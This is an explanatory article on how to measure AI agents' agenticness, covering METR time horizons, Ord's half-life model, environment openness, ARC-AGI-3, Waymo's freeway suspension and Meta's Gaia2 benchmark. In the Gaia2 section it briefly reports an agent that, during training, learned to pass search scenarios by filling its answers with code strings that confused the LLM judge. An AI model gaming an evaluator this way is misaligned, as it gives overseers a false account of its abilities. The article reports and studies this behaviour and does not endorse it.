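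Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo GC.2 because it pursues one unified goal, but Go's computational difficulty would put it at GC.4 or above. When Go is generalized to boards of any size under Japanese rules, working out which player can force a win is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the board.

These classes describe how the computing a problem requires grows as it gets larger, but a real Go board always has 19 lines each way. AlphaGo also doesn't have to play perfectly. It only has to beat its opponent, which takes little computing against a beginner and a great deal against a champion. These two facts make computing resources a worse measure of goal complexity, because the amount needed then depends on the standard of play as well as the goal.

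The measures disagree even on simple examples:

| Goal | Steps | Shortest description | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a light | One | Short | Almost none |
| Print 200 badges with random codes | 200 | Long | Almost none |
| Win a game of Go against a champion | Often more than 100 moves | Short | Very large |
| Set a country's interest rate | One | Short, unless it has to define the "right" rate | Unclear |

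A single score for goal complexity has to give more weight to either difficulty or structure. Go is high on difficulty but, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it, low on structure.

### Timing tasks on people

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention one more possibility, which is to compare the tasks a system completes with the effort they cost a human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, turned this into a measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, using 170 tasks from three collections:

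| Collection | Tasks | Time for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps of software work | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST, varied software tasks | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 7 | 8 hours each |

At the easy end, picking out the shell script from four files takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

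METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needed one hour and another needed four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts don't count, and on the two collections of longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR had no human timings for 21 tasks and estimated their lengths.

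AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task for a human, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The agent should then succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. METR (2026) gives the formula for any success rate p:

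horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

These figures are close to those of a real model. In the first version of the study, the best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues later put the 80% horizon at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon for models in general. A quoted horizon therefore means little without its success rate. A user who needs the conference to happen would care more about the 80% figure, and probably about a 99% figure, which METR doesn't publish because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

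### From two seconds to twelve hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with signs of faster growth from 2024.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks. With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models themselves had not changed, so a model's measured horizon depends partly on the choice of tasks.

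By then METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR's collection contains few very long tasks and many of their lengths are guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

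This is a problem for using the horizon as a measure of agenticness. On the enlarged collection, it clearly separates GPT-4, at under four minutes, from GPT-5, at about three and a half hours. But it could barely distinguish among the strongest models of early 2026, whose ranking matters most.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgment. In one task, the models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.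 In another, they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

### What a 12-hour horizon means

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

The humans METR timed were also new to the work, and METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. A job that takes a maintainer one hour might therefore count as a task of anywhere from 5 to 18 hours, depending on which contractor METR timed.

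A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work on which it was measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas but horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The software tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks among them.

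METR's November 2026 estimate of progress at Anthropic is also limited to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at these tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks, not on time horizons. The index grew 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models.

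METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The estimate also does not show how fast the models are improving at poorly specified goals like "do something to bring our field together".

### Why long tasks fail

Toner and colleagues give the simplest reason why long tasks are hard for agents: each extra step is another chance to fail or get stuck. As with deep goals, the losses multiply. With a success rate of p per step and n steps that must all succeed, the chance of finishing is

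pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To have an even chance of finishing the 500-step task, it can fail only about once in 720 steps.

By the same formula, a small improvement in per-step reliability can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete. At 99% per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138, twice as many, though a user who watched a single step would hardly notice the difference.

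The formula applies only if every mistake ruins the task, and many don't. Suppose the agent still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Then only one step in a thousand ruins the task, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Repair requires that the agent notices the mistake and that somebody can undo it. The conference agent can correct a wrong date in a draft programme, but it can't unsend an email telling the keynote speaker not to come.

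Kwa and colleagues found signs that newer models recover better from mistakes. They reviewed 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed because it kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 runs, and o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite fair to o1, because it had solved more of the easy tasks and so its failures came from harder ones.

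### Do agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's results looked like compounding error. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% time horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

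The model has one adjustable number per agent, while METR's curve has two, and Ord judged that it fitted about as well overall. It also predicts the horizon at any other success rate from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of only about ten minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

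The two curves nearly agree on short tasks and differ greatly on long ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, taking β = 1 in METR's formula:

| Task length | METR's curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

Ord presented his results as suggestive and asked for a formal comparison. He saw that the model didn't fit people well. About half of METR's human attempts succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The data may also combine stronger and weaker workers, and a group's overall success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer than any one person's would.

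Later data count against the simple version of the model for AI agents too. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR estimated 1 hour 10 minutes. Its success rate therefore drops earlier than a half-life predicts and then declines more slowly. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, but even at the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes.

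Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, whereas with a half-life of one hour the success rate would drop from 98% to 71% over that range. Fithian concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't show steady progress in ability.

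The strongest evidence comes from repeated attempts at the same task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of every task carried the same risk of failure, then with METR's usual six attempts per task, GPT-5 would have succeeded every time on fewer than 7% of the tasks and failed every time on fewer than 5%. Most of the variation must therefore come from differences between tasks, not from chance failures that accumulate over time.

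Ord allowed in a footnote that each task might have its own constant risk per minute, and that averaging over easy and hard tasks would then produce the slower decline. But in that case an agent would not have a single half-life. For the conference agent, the number of hours would matter less than whether the work includes something the agent can't do.

### Long runs and real work

Some tests make one run very long instead of choosing tasks that take people a long time. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, its runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), though each decision, such as ordering more drinks, is simple. The agent has to keep track of its stock and its goal over thousands of these decisions. The multi-hour software tasks in METR's collection don't test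 this ability much, since a fast agent may finish them in a fraction of the time a person needs. RE-Bench sets difficult research problems but limits each attempt to at most eight hours, so an agent could do well on Vending-Bench and badly on RE-Bench, or the reverse.

Evidence from work inside AI companies suggests much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores with company data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as that in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

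Ramez Naam is a critic of fast forecasts. Part of the gap may also come from the extrapolation, since METR's tasks can't measure such long horizons directly. Some of the gap is to be expected given METR's warnings. A company's staff know their projects well, so they need less time than METR's contractors for the same work, and few of their tasks come with an automatic score. A benchmark horizon of several days is therefore weak evidence that a developer could leave an agent alone with several days of ordinary work.

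### Is a long task a complex one?

A critic could object that these measures capture only length, and that a long goal can be simple. The thirty-year watering timer has a very long goal but requires almost no problem-solving. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take a person a thousand hours, but the thousandth problem is no more complex than the first.

METR's definition of a task partly addresses this objection. A task must be a coherent unit of work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so METR would count the thousand problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Similarly, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls a task long-horizon only if the outcome depends on keeping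 track of earlier events, respecting dependencies between parts, or recovering from problems.

Organising the conference passes both tests, though some of its parts don't. Writing 200 invitations is a short task repeated 200 times, and the organiser could divide it among 200 assistants. The choice of venue affects other parts of the work, because a later cancellation would mean revising the budget, the programme and the travel plans.

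Human time is still an imperfect guide, even for work that can't be split. Ord points out that some calculations would take a person an extremely long time but a computer almost none, while some simple spatial puzzles take a person seconds but defeat AI systems. In METR's original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success. This strong relationship holds for a particular set of software tasks, and a set full of long multiplications would presumably have given a different result.

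The time horizon also doesn't show *why* a task takes long. Making the trading program 30 times faster takes an expert eight hours, and planning a small workshop with a dozen speakers might take as long. The first task is more like Go, with one number to improve and many ways to try, while the second has many parts that have to fit together. The two tasks would rank equally on METR's scale, but the workshop would probably rank higher on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels.

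## How is the openness of an environment measured?

The time horizon rates a task by how long it takes a person, regardless of where the work happens. Two eight-hour programming jobs count the same even if one is done in a folder nobody else touches and the other on a live online shop whose customers notice every mistake. Researchers have also tried to rate the environment, but no single measure of it has become as widely used as the time horizon.

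### Seven properties

Russell and Norvig classify environments by seven properties. An environment is fully observable if the agent can see everything relevant to its choice. It is deterministic if the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. It is sequential if decisions affect later ones, and episodic if they don't. It is static if nothing changes while the agent is deciding. It is discrete if states and actions come in separate steps, and continuous if they vary smoothly, as a car's speed does. It may contain one agent or several. The agent may or may not know the rules that determine what its actions lead to.

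Here is how three environments compare:

| Property | Chess | Booking travel in a web browser | Driving on a city street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable? | Fully | Partly: a page doesn't show who else wants the last room | Partly: a parked van can hide a cyclist |
| Deterministic? | Yes | No | No |
| Episodic or sequential? | Sequential | Sequential | Sequential |
| Static? | Yes, if there is no clock | No | No |
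| Discrete or continuous? | Discrete | Mostly discrete | Continuous |
| Other agents? | One opponent | Many | Many |
| Rules known? | Yes | Partly | Mostly |

The table puts chess well below the other two, which seems right, but it doesn't show how much of each property an environment has. Noughts and crosses gets the same answers as chess, although a child can learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon. Backgammon comes out as harder than chess because it uses dice, but few people would call it a more complex environment for that reason.

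Russell and Norvig also point out that the last property, strictly speaking, describes what the agent or its designer knows rather than the environment itself. It doesn't depend on whether the agent can see everything. A solitaire player knows the rules but can't see all the cards. In a new video game, the screen may show everything even though the player doesn't know what the buttons do.

### What "open" adds

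An environment can be hard on nearly every row of the table and still be closed. Poker has hidden cards, chance and opponents who bluff, but it has only 52 cards and a few kinds of bet, so a programmer can specify in advance everything that could happen in a game. Nobody can do the same for everything a hotel's website might show or its staff might write in an email.

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster separates openness from unpredictability. In an open environment, the agent has to interpret options that aren't listed in any model of the task. He also distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. An automated trading system works in an unpredictable market, but it follows strategies that analysts defined, so it deals only with the part of the market those strategies cover. A spacecraft may operate for years far from human help, using contingency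 plans that engineers wrote before launch. An agent built on a language model can put together a new course of action after someone gives it a goal.

In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute open-endedness to the agent instead. They contrast older planning programs, whose designers fixed the possible states and listed the available actions, with systems that choose and revise their own steps, tools and even objectives. The two views are compatible if openness depends on both the system and its surroundings. A hotel's website offers only three actions to a script that clicks three buttons, but the conference agent can also use the chat window, read the cancellation policy in small print and find the name of a manager who might agree to a discount. Foster accepts that even this agent is limited by its interfaces, permissions and computing power.

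This makes openness hard to measure. Researchers can't determine it from the website alone, and they can't count options that nobody can list. Existing measures therefore cover related properties, such as how many kinds of environment a system can handle, how messy its tasks are, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar game.

### Adding up every environment

The most general proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula:

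Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer program can describe. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which by definition never exceeds 1. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

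Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about 1 in a billion, so perfect performance in the second adds only about a millionth as much to the score. Complicated environments far outnumber simple ones, but this doesn't make up for their lower weights. The weights add up to at most 1, so the environments beyond a certain complexity share only a small part of the total.

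The measure therefore gives much more credit for success in many environments than for success in complex ones. Legg and Hutter note that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complicated one. They rank it below a very basic learner that records which reward followed each action and usually repeats whatever has worked best. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

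Planning ahead also raises the score. In one of their environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and collect a bigger one on the way down. If it climbs at the start, it earns 0.25 over the first two turns, compared with less than 0.05 if it rests for both. The basic learner considers only the next reward, so it stays at the bottom except when it acts at random.

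A city street would presumably take an enormous program to describe, so a self-driving car's skill there would count for very little. The frameworks' criterion is nearly the reverse, since more complex environments count for more. An agent that does well in both simple and complex environments would rank high either way, but one that does well only in complex environments would rank high only on the frameworks' criterion.

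Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although a longer formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Agents that reason like most people do better on average when simple environments get more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. This objection seems strong for grading AI agents, because someone deciding whether to let an agent negotiate with suppliers wants to know how it copes with suppliers, and a score that favours environments described by short programs is a poor guide to that.

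Their paper also describes a case that matters for any measure of environment complexity, a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. This environment is hard to predict but trivially easy to succeed in, because none of its complexity is relevant to the goal. The open web is partly like this. The conference agent can access billions of pages but needs perhaps a dozen of them to book a hotel. Access to the rest makes its environment more complex without making its job much harder.

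Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it difficult to build a practical test from the definition. They approximated the score by running agents in environments generated from randomly sampled programs. These environments are very unlike a hotel's booking page.

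### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues at METR worried that their existing software tasks were tidier than real work, so they listed 16 "messiness" factors and gave each task in their two collections of longer tasks a point for every factor that applied. Some factors concern the environment, such as whether it changes by itself, whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake or run out of a limited resource, and whether the agent has to coordinate with others in real time. Others concern the job, such as whether the agent must search for information and whether a person has to judge the result.

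The tasks scored 3.2 out of 16 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Organising the conference would score at least six, with one point for each factor in the previous paragraph.

They then compared each task's success rate with the rate they would expect from its length alone. Each extra point of messiness went with a drop of about 8 percentage points relative to that expected rate. If two tasks each take a person two hours but one has three more messy features, agents should succeed at the messier one about 24 percentage points less often. The environment therefore makes a difference that the time horizon doesn't capture, which is a good reason to grade it separately. However, newer models had improved on the messier tasks about as fast as on the cleaner ones, and Kwa and colleagues saw no sign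 of a plateau specific to messy work.

The 8-point figure shouldn't be extended to something like the conference, because METR had no tasks that messy. The score also weights every factor equally, though an irreversible mistake can ruin a task, while another of the 16 factors, whether the task comes from real life, may hardly affect it. Since several factors describe how the work is marked, a high score doesn't necessarily mean an open environment. For example, the lack of an automatic marking scheme would raise the score of a philosophy essay, even one written in an empty room.

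The original analysis covers models up to early 2025. METR's November 2026 update didn't settle whether messiness still lowers newer models' performance as much, but it found that they did worse when success depended on judgment, which also suggests that messiness lowers performance.

### Games without instructions

Unfamiliarity is easier to test than messiness because a researcher can invent a new environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, hired a small team of game developers to do this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the 135 small games they made, 110 of which are private.

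The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player how the game works or what counts as winning. The instructions for AI models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and then explain only how to submit a move. The player has to find out what the keys do, guess the aim, and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

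The developers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects so that knowledge of the world would help as little as possible. They also used a rough test to check that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, for example 1,000 lines of code when each game needed 1,000 on its own. Random play had to fail almost always, except on the introductory levels.

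A system's score depends on how many moves it needs. For each level it completes, the score is

(human moves / AI moves)²

with a cap for systems that beat the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. This penalises an agent that tries everything until something works, which is important if the aim is to measure how well it makes sense of a new place.

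The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person can finish every game. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published that May, reported that these two newer models still scored below 0.5%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

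### One model, two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The difference is mainly in what the model can remember.

OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8%, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed much of the low score to the test software. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. The model could see its recent moves but not the reasons for them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model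 wrote only a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it uses a standard setup, without any one company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish scores from both the standard setup and the adapted one. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

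The scores for four models show how much this matters. The adapted figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the setup, but it is too high to be the standard one:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but slightly behind it on the adapted one, so which model handles unfamiliar environments better depends on who manages the memory.

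Most of the ability to work out an unfamiliar game must come from the newer models rather than the adapted software, which contains no hints about the games. With the same kind of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on public games that the foundation considers easier than the private ones. OpenAI's models also improved on ARC Prize's own setups, from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 in March to 70.3% in November. The adapted software provides continuity, without which a model can lose what it has learned.

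GPT-6 Astra's results support this reading. ARC Prize varied how much the model reasoned before each move. The model's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted memory, even with no reasoning. Extra reasoning seems to have helped mostly by compensating for information lost from the model's memory.

Some software does supply the strategy. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built a scaffold while looking at a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that such results partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the scaffold, and it keeps them off its official leaderboard. When a scaffold raises the score in one environment but not in another, its help was probably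 specific to the first.

The line between these two kinds of help isn't always clear. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard with an openly available model and a single graphics processor. The model tests its guesses with short runs of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder didn't train it on the test games, but a person designed the strategy of writing down rejected ideas, which would help in most unfamiliar environments. He attributes the score to many such choices together and not to any single component.

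Someone grading agenticness needs to assess the whole system, so the adapted score is the better guide to a product that ships with that memory. OpenAI says ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex both do. The standard score measures only how well a model manages when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

### How open is a new game?

With the adapted memory, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that current systems can explore an unknown environment, infer its goal and act on what they learn roughly as efficiently as people do. However, the games are hard mainly on one of Russell and Norvig's dimensions in the table. The rules are unknown, but the games are deterministic, discrete and static between moves. ARC Prize itself says that the games' mechanics and goals are closed-ended and do not represent the open-endedness of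 the real world.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are hardly open by Foster's definition, which concerns agents that must interpret described options, such as a supplier's offer or a clause in a contract. The games contain no language by design. The player has a handful of actions, and the difficulty is in discovering what they do. For the conference agent, the difficulty is often in choosing among thousands of possible emails rather than in discovering what sending one does.

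A benchmark can also measure unfamiliarity only until models become familiar with its style. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the colour codes of the earlier ARC puzzles without being told what they were, which suggests that its training data contained many such puzzles. Developers can generate millions of similar tasks and train on them, so that a nominally new task is no longer very unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 uses private games that differ from its public ones to try to delay this.

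### A closed freeway

Waymo's self-driving cars, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated highly for goal complexity, work in an environment nobody designed as a test. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even allowing for Waymo having done the analysis, that is a lot of driving on streets full of other people.

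On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States for the second time that year.

By openness, Foster means that a system has to interpret what it sees in order to respond correctly. A freeway can require this even though it looks easier than a city street, with no pedestrians or crossings and all traffic on one side moving in the same direction. Russell and Norvig's list gives much the same answers for both. During a freeway closure, a line of patrol cars moving slowly across the lanes is an instruction to stay behind them. A self-driving car that treated them as slow traffic would have every reason to overtake.

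A car can have an excellent average record and still handle such cases badly. Suppose it meets a closure like this once in five million miles and gets it wrong half the time. Over 270 million miles, it would meet 54 closures and make 27 mistakes. If none of the mistakes injured anyone, its injury statistics would be the same as those of a car that made no mistakes. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is insensitive to rare events in the same way.

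The statistics also cover only the roads where Waymo chose to run its cars. After the suspension, it continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. But it had stopped driving on freeways, the hardest part of its environment, so safety data collected from then on would not show how safely its cars drive there.

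## How is the handling of ambiguity and changing inputs tested?

A self-driving car that meets a closed freeway at least knows where its passenger wants to go. An office assistant may not know even that much. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to "book the usual place for Friday", and the restaurant closes after the assistant has booked it. The assistant needs four abilities:

- choosing the means, because the user didn't say whether to phone, email or use the website
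- noticing that the end is unclear, if the calendar shows two restaurants that could be "usual"
- revising the plan when the restaurant closes
- keeping the goal while revising the plan, so that the user doesn't end up with a cheaper table on Saturday

Frameworks for agenticness often combine some of these abilities. Staufer and colleagues, for example, use a single criterion for handling under-specified instructions and adapting to new tasks. But an assistant could be good at only one of the two. It could replace the closed restaurant within a minute even if it had originally picked the wrong restaurant.

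### A simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, covers the first three abilities in one setting. It simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service, and provides 101 tools for operating them. Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios in five groups of 160. Execution and search scenarios require long sequences of steps. Ambiguity scenarios add an unclear request, adaptability scenarios add a change of circumstances, and time scenarios add a deadline. The researchers also reran 160 scenarios with "noise", such as tools that fail at random.

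A program compares every action that changes something on the phone, such as sending an email, with a list of the necessary actions. The agent can look things up any number of times. On 450 runs that people had also graded, the program's grades matched theirs 98% of the time.

| Scenarios | GPT-5 (high), one attempt | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking, one attempt | GPT-5.4, any of three attempts | Claude Opus 4.7, any of three attempts |
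|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 69.2% | 62.1% | 81.2% | 88.1% |
| Search | 79.6% | 60.6% | 92.4% | 95.6% |
| Ambiguity | 51.9% | 27.3% | 41.4% | 71.6% |
| Adaptability | 40.4% | 42.1% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Time | 0.0% | 8.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Noise | 35.4% | 31.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The scores for the two newer models come from *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), which translated the scenarios into ten languages and also ran the English originals. Its scoring is more generous because a scenario counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, whereas an agent booking a table for a real user gets only one. The scaffold and reasoning settings also differ, so GPT-5.4's lower ambiguity score doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-5 at noticing ambiguity.

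Developers can also train models on Gaia2. In Froger and colleagues' training experiments, an agent learned to pass search scenarios by filling its answers with strings of code that confused the language model judging them. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on style. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on 458 of the public scenarios, so some future agents will have been trained with the apps and tools used in the test.

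### Choosing the means

In one execution scenario, the user wants one year added to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. The agent must work out for itself that this means reading the contacts, filtering them by age and editing each match. "Book a table for four at Bruno's on Friday at eight" would be a task of the same kind. The 2026 models in the table handle most such tasks.

Agents can gather information however they like and do independent steps in any order, but the checking program accepts only one set of changes. An agent that uses the Messages app fails if the annotator used the Chats app. Linguists who worked with Caciolai and colleagues found that an agent could fail for correcting its own harmless mistake, even though the phone ended up in the right state. Some failures are therefore weak evidence about the agent's choice of means.

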